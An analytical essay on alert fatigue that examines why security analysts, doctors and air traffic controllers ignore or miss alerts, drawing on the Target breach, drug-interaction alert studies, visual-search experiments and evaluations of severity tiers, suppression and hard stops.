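People wrote about these three cases because they ended badly, and the public hears only about cases that somebody agrees to reveal. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), in *The downsides of automating health care*, praises the San Francisco hospital for publicizing the overdose, and the staff, the patient and his mother for letting Wachter tell their stories. When an analyst follows up an alert and stops an attack, or a doctor reads a dose warning and corrects the order, usually nobody writes about it. Nobody counts the false alarms that the same people rightly dismissed that day.

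If Target's SOC received 300 events a day, it received about 3,900 between November 30 and December 12. The attackers installed the second program five times in all. If each installation produced one event, and Symantec's detection also reached the SOC around then, six of the 3,900 events came from this attack. Assuming the rest were harmless, a team that dismissed every event without looking would have been right 99.8% of the time, and a careful team would have dismissed almost as many.

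It would be fairer to judge Target's analysts only on alerts that resembled the one they got wrong. If "malware.binary" appeared ten times that month, they could easily have checked each one, and the failure is hard to excuse. If it appeared 3,000 times, nearly always for harmless files, Target might not have had enough staff to investigate them all. Neither Target nor the Senate staff said how often it appeared, and the consultants' "hundreds" a day was a guess.

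Knowing the outcome also inflates the apparent cost of a miss. The rule for setting a threshold should use the average cost of missing a real intrusion, and most intrusions do far less damage than the theft of 40 million card numbers from Target. On November 30, the analysts could not know how much damage this one would do. Mulligan told the Senate Commerce Committee that Target recorded $61 million in costs for the breach in the last quarter of 2013, and Senator Claire McCaskill put the cost to banks and credit unions at about $200 million. If checking an alert costs $1,000, applying the rule with Target's $61 million alone would make it worthwhile to investigate any alert with more than about a 1 in 61,000 chance of being real.

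Investigators also have an easier task than analysts did. They start from a known program on a known server and search backward for anything connected with it, so every match looks like a clear warning. Journalists also have a better story when a warning was ignored. Four of the 11 known attacks at the Illinois SOC set off no alert, and attacks like these could cause just as much harm. Famous cases therefore probably overstate how often a breach comes with a usable warning.

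None of the three accounts can establish alert fatigue, in the sense of a declining response to alerts, because none records how the same people had responded to similar alerts earlier. The chart reviews of drug-interaction alerts are better evidence on this point because their samples included overrides whether or not anyone was harmed. Most inappropriate overrides did no detectable harm, so a study of only the harmed patients would have missed most of the mistakes and all the correct dismissals.

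Single cases can still disprove a general claim. The Target breach shows that a company can still be breached after its software detects an attack. But single cases are much less reliable as a guide to causes. Both retailers had turned off automatic malware removal, which looks like an obvious mistake, but if the consultants were right that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, so did many companies that never suffered such a breach.

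## Why people stop responding to alerts

Target's analysts may have passed over the FireEye alerts because alerts with that label were usually false, because they had seen the label too often to notice it, or because they had too many other events to review that day. These reasons match three general explanations of alert fatigue, and each calls for a different remedy.

Reasoned discounting means that people respond to alerts about as often as they have found worthwhile. If a type of alert has nearly always been false, they stop spending time on it. Desensitization means that people respond less with repeated exposure, even if the alerts are right as often as before. For example, someone who has approved dozens of requests from an AI agent in a row might stop reading them. Overload means that people would respond if they could, but they get more alerts than they have time for.

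The explanations predict different things when one condition changes and the others stay the same:

| What changes | Reasoned discounting | Desensitization | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share of the alerts is false | Response falls | No change | No change |
| People see the same alert more often | No change | Response falls | No change |
| More alerts arrive at once | No change | No change | Response falls |
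| An old alert gets a new look | No change | Response recovers | No change |

These conditions usually change together. When a hospital switches to a longer list of drug interactions, it gets more warnings, the warnings repeat more often, and a smaller share of them are useful. Any of these three changes could explain the sharp rise in overrides in the intensive care units that switched to commercial software.

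### When an alert is worth checking

Reasoned discounting can be written as a rule. Let r be the precision of an alert, B the benefit of catching a real event, and K the cost of checking one alert, with B and K in the same unit. Every check costs K, and a share r of the checks brings the benefit B. Checking therefore pays when

r × B > K

Dividing both sides by r gives B > K / r, where K / r is the average effort needed to find one real event. At 2% precision, a person has to check 50 alerts on average to find one. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one takes 500 minutes, which is more than a working day.

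| Precision | Alerts checked per real event | Time per real event, at 10 minutes a check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 20 minutes |
| 8% | 12 | 2 hours |
| 2% | 50 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 167 hours |
| 1 in 13,000 | 13,000 | 2,167 hours |

The last row uses the Illinois SOC's precision when only successful attacks count as real events. One person checking alerts in random order would need more than a year of full-time work to find one successful attack. Nobody would do the job that way, even though it might be worth it if the attack would cost millions of dollars.

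B includes only the benefit that the check adds. If software has already blocked an attack, or a doctor has knowingly combined two drugs, an accurate alert may not be worth reading. A person who checks a real alert may also fail to recognize it. If c is the chance of recognizing a real event during a check, the condition becomes r × c × B > K.

K includes whatever else the person could have done with the time, so the rule also accounts for overload. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Axelsson's security officer got 102 alerts a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take 17 hours, so the officer could not do every check, even if each one was worthwhile on its own. At that pace, an analyst with eight hours can check 48 alerts. If 96 equally promising alerts arrive, the analyst's response rate falls to 50%, even though the analyst trusts the alerts as much as before.

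The rule also depends on whose burdens and benefits count. In the later intensive care study of drug alerts, reading about 43 interaction alerts would prevent one injury if acting on the useful ones eliminated the whole difference in injuries between inappropriate and appropriate overrides. At ten seconds an alert, that is about seven minutes of reading. Even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, most patients would surely want their doctors to spend 70 minutes reading alerts to prevent an injury. The doctor loses time, gets interrupted, and rarely learns that an injury was prevented. So a doctor can reasonably discount alerts based on that experience and still read too few of them for the patients' good.

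### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In laboratory experiments, researchers can set an alarm's reliability and measure how people respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. For example, a person who expected 75% of alarms to be true would respond to about 75% of them. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

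People responded more often to more reliable alarms, which supports reasoned discounting, but the rule recommends checking either all alarms or none if they look the same and take the same effort to check. Suppose that 75% of alarms are true and that ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Someone who responds to every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for someone who responds to a random 75% of them. Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms would be much worse when few alarms are true. Someone who responded to a random 2% of alarms because 2% were true would catch one real event in 50.

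Matching response rate to alert precision makes more sense outside the laboratory, where alarms differ from one another. An analyst who answers the more suspicious alerts, or answers more alerts on quiet days, will also have a response rate that rises gradually with precision. We can't tell this sensible selection from guessing using response records alone.

False alarms can also slow people's responses without stopping them. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) examines how the precision of a warning affects how quickly people respond. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that people respond more slowly after repeated false alarms. A slow response would still have helped in the Target breach, but it might not help in an airplane cockpit.

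People also draw information from the absence of a warning. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls acting on a warning "compliance" and trusting the absence of one "reliance". In his example, a simplified cockpit system warns the pilot about ice in the carburetor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who complies acts when the warning comes on, and one who relies on the system doesn't look for ice while it is off.

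One would expect false alarms mainly to weaken compliance and misses mainly to weaken reliance. In the invented hospital at the start, only 90 of 1,080 alerts were true, but only 10 of the 8,920 orders that raised no alert were dangerous. A doctor there would have good reason to doubt each warning but to trust the software when it raised none. This is risky because a doctor who has stopped reading the warnings may still prescribe less carefully, assuming the software would flag anything dangerous. The override rate measures only compliance, so it would not reveal this excess reliance.

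*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the experiment that first suggested the distinction, also found that people did not make the best use of a warning system's information, whether or not the warnings were valid. Other experiments found the same problem with aids of very different quality. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people decided whether a signal was present with help from an automated aid that gave its judgment and how certain it was. A detector as sensitive as this aid is right about 93% of the time if it is equally likely to miss a signal that is present and to report one that is absent. Even so, people using the aid did little better than predicted by the least efficient way of combining their judgment with the aid's, and they combined the two much less efficiently than pairs of people working together do.

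Unreliable alerts can also do harm because people trust them too much, which is nearly the reverse of alert fatigue. Wickens and Dixon (2007) are usually cited for the claim that an aid with a reliability below about 75% is worse than none. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which cites them, makes the more careful claim that below roughly that threshold, people may keep depending on the aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

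The 75% figure in these experiments describes how well a detector separates real events from harmless cases, not its precision. The paper gives the cutoff as a d′ of 1.35, where d′ measures that ability regardless of where the detector's alert threshold is set. A detector that catches 75% of real events and raises no alert on 75% of harmless cases has this score, but its precision is 75% only if half of all cases are real. The intrusion detector that catches 70% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, has a d′ of about 3.6, far above the cutoff. Yet on Axelsson's network only 1.4% of its alerts would be true. An organization that scrapped every detector with a precision below 75% would discard many good ones.

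### Overlooking a rare event during a check

Low precision can also affect how well people search once they have decided to check. A radiologist reading screening mammograms, or an analyst opening 50 alerts to find one attack, is searching for something that is usually absent.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects on a noisy background, somewhat like the contents of a suitcase in an X-ray scanner. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% of the displays did.

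Players of an airport-screening game usually missed the rarest forbidden items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these in only 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players may not recognize an object they have hardly ever seen.

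The effect also appears among experts at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which a hospital's screening service mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The service added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer, and no radiologist reported recognizing a test case. The group missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed during ordinary work.

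The two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers. In the later session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, which would work against the result the study found. But people may also concentrate better for three hours when they know that someone is grading them, and the study can't rule that out.

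When targets are rare, experiments mostly show people demanding stronger evidence before they report one. If they were only seeing less well, they should both miss more targets and raise more false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the evidence people required rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The average shift is probably too high, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals published the more striking results, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. The direction of the shift is consistent.

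Some of this shift is reasonable. The same shadow on a mammogram deserves less concern in a screening clinic than in a test set full of cancers, because cancer is rarer in the clinic. So a higher miss rate for rare events doesn't prove that people are tired or careless, since they may be accounting for the low base rate. Whether the shift is the right response depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

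Other misses are slips. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar tool search with 20 people. Each person judged 1,400 displays, pressing one key if a tool was present and another if it was absent. Half of them could also press a third key during the next display to reverse their last answer. A tool appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays.

| Share of displays with a tool | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses, correction allowed |
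|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, people in the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools. This means they had seen well over half of the tools they missed, but had pressed "absent" out of habit before they could stop themselves. People also responded about a quarter of a second faster just before a miss than just before a correct detection. This resembles the junior doctors who dismissed familiar alerts by title or color, and it is the closest the search literature comes to desensitization. The sample was small, with ten people in each group. The effect has proved hard to remove in later work, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it particularly stubborn.

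Pressing the wrong key is also an unlikely cause of missed cancers. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and they cited a study that found no effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. The misses that Evans and colleagues later found must have come mostly from something else. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander when targets are rare. However, in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

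A security analyst's chance of recognizing a real event, c, may therefore fall along with precision. If checking alerts were like the tool search, an analyst at 2% precision would miss 31% of the real events, and each event found would take about 725 minutes instead of 500. But reading logs is different from glancing at pictures, and nobody has measured c for analysts over a long run of false alarms, so these figures only illustrate how large the risk could be.

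Caruso and colleagues found that people demanded even more evidence before reporting a target when they were told after each answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback nearly always confirms that "absent" was correct. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks have instead started to count borderline cases as the rare thing. Analysts and doctors seldom learn whether a dismissal was right, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much evidence they come to demand.

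### Repetition and overload in clinical records

Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitization using records of ordinary work, where nobody controlled the precision of the alerts. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for clinicians who received fewer. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%. For example, an acceptance rate of 20% would fall to 14% with one more reminder per visit and to about 10% with two more.

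Overload predicts this pattern, and other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite are consistent with it. In one review of patient charts, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. In a trial of public health messages, each extra message per week cut the odds that recipients could recall a message's content by 41%. But a systematic review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode. Hospitals also differ in what they warn about, so comparing them could easily hide an effect of alert volume.

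Two results from the New York clinics don't fit the overload explanation well. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. After adjustment, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were nearly twice as likely to accept reminders, even though the drug alerts also took up their time. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as having patients who take many drugs, explains this.

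They also counted repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. The chance of overriding a repeated reminder was 87.9% if the clinician had overridden it the first time and 51.9% if the clinician had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%.

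Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as evidence of overload, since clinicians have to deal with each one. They also note that a repeat is usually uninformative, much like a false alarm, and if so, the result fits reasoned discounting better. A doctor who has considered a warning about a patient and rejected it learns nothing from seeing it again. The 99.9% may only mean that doctors do not change their minds about the same patient without a new reason, rather than that they have stopped responding altogether.

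Nurse practitioners, whose advanced training allows them to prescribe, accepted 0.9% of drug alerts, compared with 0.2% for physicians. Both groups worked in the same clinics with the same software, and the gap grew slightly after adjusting for the number of alerts and repeats. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may accept more advice because they have less training in pharmacology. Under the rule, the same warning would have a larger B for a reader who knows less about the interaction. But acceptance was so low that it could hardly fall further, so the drug alerts are a poor test of any explanation.

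There is little evidence of desensitization in clinical records. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and the response rate peaked early and then dropped for only one. That was a flu vaccination reminder, and by late in the season more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Response rates for two others rose slowly for about six months and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern. The clinicians were also receiving thousands of other alerts a year, so any general desensitization would have set in before the new reminders appeared.

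Ancker and colleagues cite one study that did find a decline, in which doctors' response to alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. They describe this as 2.7% a week, but a fall of that size is closer to 1% a week. The doctors may well have become desensitized, but the alerts may also have become less useful as doctors ran out of patients they had not already considered. As with the flu reminder, to show that response fell while precision stayed the same, someone would have to judge whether the later alerts were as good as the earlier ones.

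### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

The idea that false alarms lead people to ignore alerts is often called the "cry wolf" effect. Air traffic control seems a likely place to find it. Software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close, and many of these conflict alerts turn out to be unnecessary. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities, which handle aircraft between airports, were nuisances, along with 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low. The estimate relied partly on which alerts controllers responded to, so it can't show whether they were right to ignore the others.

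*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. The tracks showed whether an alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. The controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

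This is good evidence that frequent false alarms do not always make people neglect true ones, but reasoned discounting predicts the same result. With 53% of alerts true, controllers have to check fewer than two alerts on average to find a real conflict. Checking only requires looking at a screen they are already watching, and a miss could end in a collision, so r × B is much larger than K. The early responses also suggest that controllers were watching the traffic itself and did not need the alerts to notice most conflicts. Their reliance on the system, in Meyer's sense, was low, which protected them from its errors. With only five facilities to compare, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

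The American study could not test a system as unreliable as the one in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, which examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them false, which is 99.4%, not the 99.9% the paper reports. The two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had stopped responding, so the researchers surveyed 26 controllers instead. The risk of neglect is greatest when almost no alerts are true, but such systems also produce the fewest true alerts for measuring it.

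### Which remedy fits which cause

Reasoned discounting has the most support. It accounts for the matching in the alarm experiments, the extra evidence people demand when targets are rare, people's responses to repeated reminders, and the steady response of the air traffic controllers. It implies that asking people to be more vigilant will achieve little if the alerts stay the same. Raising r helps, and so does lowering K, since halving the time a check takes helps exactly as much as doubling precision. In the test of SOC analysts by Moosmann and colleagues, the useful clue to one alarm was a single domain name among 31,518 logged events. An alert that displayed the name would have been no more precise, but much quicker to check.

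People also have to notice that the alerts have improved, and the override rate is a poor measure of whether they have noticed. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction warnings. If the retired warnings were half of the total and pharmacists had always overridden them, the rate would have fallen by that much even if pharmacists treated the remaining alerts exactly as before. To detect a change in behavior, the hospital would need to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after.

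Overload is a plausible second cause when many alerts reach one person within a few minutes. The remedies are to send fewer alerts at once, rank them, or move them to a better moment. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that a prompt to update a resuscitation plan appeared when the doctor had opened a patient's chart for a specific purpose and the plan was not a priority. Another said that useless alerts caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them. Sending fewer of those alerts would save that doctor little effort, so it would probably change nothing else.

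A hospital could test for overload by withholding a random half of its low-stakes reminders from some clinicians, which would reduce the volume without changing the precision. If those clinicians then accepted a larger share of the remaining reminders, volume was part of the problem. If they did not, the hospital would know to work on the reminders' content.

The remedy for desensitization is to change how an alert looks or to retire old alerts. That should help with the habitual clicks that Fleck and Mitroff found, as should letting people undo an answer. But a new look would not help an analyst who reads the alert and rightly expects it to be false. It might even make things worse for a while, because people would spend time on false alerts that they had learned to skip.

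Rare events need a further remedy because even a willing reviewer may miss them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only one worked: inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, between long stretches in which they were rare. It also led to more false alarms. This fits the idea that people set their threshold by how common they expect targets to be, and that a burst of targets resets it. It also means that part of the gain in detection comes from a looser threshold, which reviewers could have adopted if asked to report weaker evidence. Inserting known cases into real work does not always improve on older methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that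 such cases did not improve detection beyond what a breast-screening program gets by having two people read each image.

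## Reducing alerts by severity tiers, suppression and hard stops

Mixing cases with known answers into real work may help reviewers search better, but hospitals and SOCs more often change the alerts themselves. They rank alerts by severity, remove the ones that rarely help, or block an action so that nobody can click past the warning. SOC staff also rewrite the rules that trigger their alerts.

### Severity tiers

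In a tiered system, the severity of an alert determines how hard it is to ignore. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built its own outpatient software with three tiers of interaction alert:

- Tier 1 was a hard stop, and the doctor could not order the two drugs together.
- Tier 2 interrupted the doctor, who had to cancel the order or give a reason for overriding.
- Tier 3 displayed a message without interrupting.

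The best-known test of tiers, *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), analyzed 71,350 alerts from two academic hospitals in one health system. Both hospitals used the same interaction database, but only one sorted its alerts into tiers. Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34% at the other hospital. For the next level down, the rates were 29% and 10%.

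The 100% figure is a result of the design, because doctors could not override a hard stop. *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), a Patient Safety Solutions newsletter on the study, reports that hard stops made up 0.2% of alerts, which is at most about 140 of the 71,350. The 29% figure is more informative, since doctors at both hospitals could override those alerts.

Accounts of the study disagree about whether alerts interrupted doctors at the hospital without tiers. Patient Safety Solutions says none did, in which case the comparison mainly shows that doctors respond more to alerts that interrupt them. But *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide from a 2007 meeting, gives almost the same results and attributes the difference to fewer interruptive alerts at the tiered hospital. That makes sense only if the other hospital's alerts interrupted doctors too. The Brigham's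 software also interrupted doctors for all three levels before it had tiers, so the slide is probably right.

In 2015 the Brigham replaced its software with a commercial system and a purchased interaction database, which raised interruptive interaction alerts about sixfold. All three severity levels now interrupted the doctor and differed only in color, icon and label. The alerts appeared in a batch when the doctor signed the orders, and one click could dismiss them all. Doctors accepted 30.7% of interruptive interaction alerts in the old system and 6.2% in the new one.

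Adding many trivial warnings would lower the acceptance rate even if doctors treated every serious warning as before. To test whether this explained the decline, researchers compared warnings about the same pairs of drugs in both systems. Acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9% for the warning about citalopram, an antidepressant, with omeprazole, a stomach drug, and from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with warfarin. With the new software, doctors also overrode about four in five alerts for three pairs that the old software had never allowed. The change in which drug pairs set off alerts therefore can't explain the whole decline.

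The hospital then tested the effect of volume by turning off tier 3 alerts in March 2016, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for tier 1 alerts and from 6.9% to 9.2% for tier 2 alerts. These rates compare the same kinds of alert before and after, so the increase probably reflects a real change in behavior. Volume does matter, but halving it recovered only about a tenth of the drop in tier 2 acceptance. Interruptive alerts were still almost three times as frequent as in the old system, so a deeper cut might have helped more.

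The researchers thought the loss of clear tiers was the main reason for the decline. That is plausible, but the hospital changed the timing of the alerts and introduced the one-click override on the same day, so the study can't separate the effects. Doctors may also have stopped trusting the alerts. If so, removing the useless ones would restore their trust only slowly.

Other evidence suggests that an alert's appearance matters more than its severity grade. In a study of 50,788 interaction alerts at several sites, the odds of acceptance were 4.75 times as high for alerts with better display, such as more visible colors and shapes, and 1.74 times as high for greater severity. But the study was observational, and hospitals that design their alerts well may also choose them well.

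### Deciding which alerts to remove

In Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues (2012), *Drug–drug interactions that should be non-interruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue*, an expert panel recommended which drug interactions software could safely show without interrupting the doctor. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, the team started with 4,077 drug pairs that had set off 158,794 alerts in six months, an average of 39 per pair. Another panel agreed on 15 severe interactions that every electronic record should warn about, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site.

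Lists like these leave out most interactions, and hospitals don't have to adopt them. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* (McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues, 2016) concluded that interaction alerts were still not standardized. Many hospitals therefore do their own reviews. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has a program in which staff review and retire alerts. *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* (Parke, Santiago and colleagues, 2015) describes a panel at one medical center that examined the 201 alerts that fired most often over three months and lowered the severity of 99 of them, based on package inserts and other evidence.

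Patient Safety Solutions recommends reviewing each alert one month and three months after launch, and removing or reconsidering any with a high override rate. The override rate is useful for choosing which alerts to review, but it is a bad reason to remove one. In the later intensive care study of interaction alerts, clinicians overrode 92% of alerts, and 17% of all alerts were useful warnings that they wrongly dismissed. A hospital that removed alerts based on override rate alone would have lost all of these warnings.

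Making an alert passive may have the same effect as removing it, but the evidence is mixed. Patient Safety Solutions cites a study in which non-interruptive reminders to order laboratory tests did not increase testing, and it compares such reminders to web advertisements that people learn to ignore. A systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that all four studies of purely passive alerts reported better prescribing, but none was a randomized trial. Until a hospital has measured whether its doctors respond to passive alerts, it should assume that most go unread.

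For some warnings, the software can do the recommended task itself. Patient Safety Solutions suggests that an order for a blood thinner could automatically include the blood tests needed to monitor it, under a protocol the medical staff has approved. This would avoid cases where doctors override an alert with "will monitor" and then forget.

Software can also use facts about the patient to decide whether to warn. One hospital changed its alerts about drug pairs that raise potassium, which can be dangerous for the heart, so that recent blood results determined the severity. Alerts in the study fell from 1,461 to 89, and acceptance rose from 24.4% to 87.6%. Another hospital added patient data and severity tiers to its interaction alerts and improved their display, among other changes. Together, the changes made doctors about four times as likely to accept an alert when prescribing, even though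 alerts more than doubled, from 1,087 to 2,630 over periods of equal length. Acceptance can therefore improve even when doctors see more alerts, though it isn't clear from the study which of the changes was responsible.

### A trial of fewer alerts in intensive care

The strongest test of suppression took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan. The Dutch interaction database was designed for patients outside the hospital, and intensive care staff already monitor their patients continuously, so a warning to watch a patient closely adds little. A panel of intensive care specialists and hospital pharmacists rated the interactions and kept those that needed unusual monitoring or that doctors should always avoid. The software stopped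 warning about the ones the panel considered irrelevant.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually gets the new system but in random order. One more unit switched each month, and the analysis compared patients treated before and after the switch. Across 9,887 patients, the rate of high-risk combinations given to patients fell from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations, a 26% reduction. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (confidence interval 5% to 18%).

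This is better evidence than a change in override rates, because the researchers counted the drugs that patients received. But four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may come from having any alerts at all. All the units were also due to receive reports comparing their use of risky combinations with that of other units, which could have changed prescribing too.

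The main outcome covered only the drug combinations that the panel considered high-risk, so it would not show whether doctors prescribed more of the suppressed combinations after the warnings disappeared. Bakker and colleagues planned to record injuries from interactions as a secondary outcome, but a trial of about 10,000 patients has little power to detect a small increase in injuries.

### Why higher acceptance is a poor goal

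Hospitals often judge these changes by whether the acceptance rate rises, but the rate also rises when a hospital removes useful alerts along with useless ones. In the hypothetical hospital at the start, the software raised 1,080 alerts a month, 90 for dangerous orders. Suppose the doctors accept 60 of those 90 and dismiss everything else. The acceptance rate is about 6%, and 40 of the 100 dangerous orders go through, 30 because doctors dismissed the alert and 10 because the software missed them.

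Suppose the hospital keeps only its narrowest rule, which raises 20 alerts, 18 of them true, and the doctors accept all 18. The acceptance rate rises to 90%, but 82 dangerous orders go through.

Real changes can produce the same pattern. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after an urban medical center stopped showing interaction alerts below the "severe" level. The share of all medication orders with at least one alert of any kind fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The table shows what happened to the interaction alerts there and after two other changes. Accepted alerts are the number of alerts multiplied by the acceptance rate.

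| Change | Alerts before and after | Acceptance rate before and after | Accepted alerts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban medical center shows only severe interactions | 19,217 and 4,461 | 2.1% and 3.9% | about 404 and 174 |
| Hospital uses blood results for potassium alerts | 1,461 and 89 | 24.4% and 87.6% | about 356 and 78 |
| Brigham switches to commercial software | 2 and 11 per 100 orders | 30.7% and 6.2% | about 0.6 and 0.7 per 100 orders |

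At the medical center, the acceptance rate nearly doubled, but the number of accepted alerts fell by more than half. The hospital had removed nearly 15,000 alerts, and doctors accepted about 230 fewer than before.

However, a lower count doesn't prove that patients were worse off, because some of the accepted alerts may have led doctors to change safe orders. This is especially likely in the potassium example, where the old software warned about patients whose blood results were fine. In a randomized trial with 2,140 potassium alerts, doctors accepted fewer alerts when the alert displayed a low potassium level. That was probably an improvement, since a patient with low potassium is at less risk from a drug that raises it.

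Doctors accepted about the same number of alerts per 100 orders under the Brigham's two systems, though the figures are rounded and the acceptance rates differed fivefold. Under the new system, they accepted fewer of the warnings that appeared in both, so the new total must include many that the old system would have shown only as messages or not at all. Neither the acceptance rate nor the number accepted shows whether prescribing became safer.

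When the Brigham turned off tier 3 alerts, it lost some alerts that doctors would have accepted, but doctors accepted a larger share of the remaining ones. Doctors had accepted about 5% of tier 3 alerts, judging by the overall figures, and tier 3 made up about half of the interaction alerts. So for every 100 interaction alerts before the change, the hospital lost about 2.5 accepted tier 3 alerts and gained about 1.2 accepted alerts from the other tiers. Even without counting the time it saved doctors, the change was probably worthwhile if tier 1 and 2 interactions are at least twice as dangerous as tier 3 interactions. But the study did not track injuries, so whether the change made patients safer is unknown.

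Few evaluations have measured harm from removed alerts, and before-and-after studies are poorly suited to measuring it. Of the 56 studies without random assignment in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, only 12 accounted for seasonal changes. The harm may also be too small to detect in a single hospital. If the 230 lost acceptances at the medical center would have prevented about 9.4 injuries per 100, the rate suggested by the intensive care study, the hospital would have had about 22 extra injuries in five months. If interactions below the "severe" level carry a tenth of that risk, it would have had about two among 245,757 orders.

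A hospital can get a better estimate by letting a retired rule run silently. The software keeps recording when the rule would have fired, and a pharmacist reviews a random sample. If the pharmacist reviewed 300 of the nearly 15,000 removed alerts and found none that should have changed an order, the hospital could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were useful. That would still allow for almost 150 useful alerts in five months, so the pharmacist should review a larger share of the alerts for interactions that could do serious harm.

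### Hard stops

A hard stop makes an alert impossible to ignore and can change prescribing much more than a warning can. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested one for orders that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that increases the risk of serious bleeding in people taking warfarin. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia to standard practice or a "nearly hard stop". To get past the hard stop, a prescriber had to check with a pharmacist, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health column.

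According to Penn Medicine, the clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of these set off alerts. A response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 hard stops (57.2%) and 20 of 148 alerts in the control group (13.5%).

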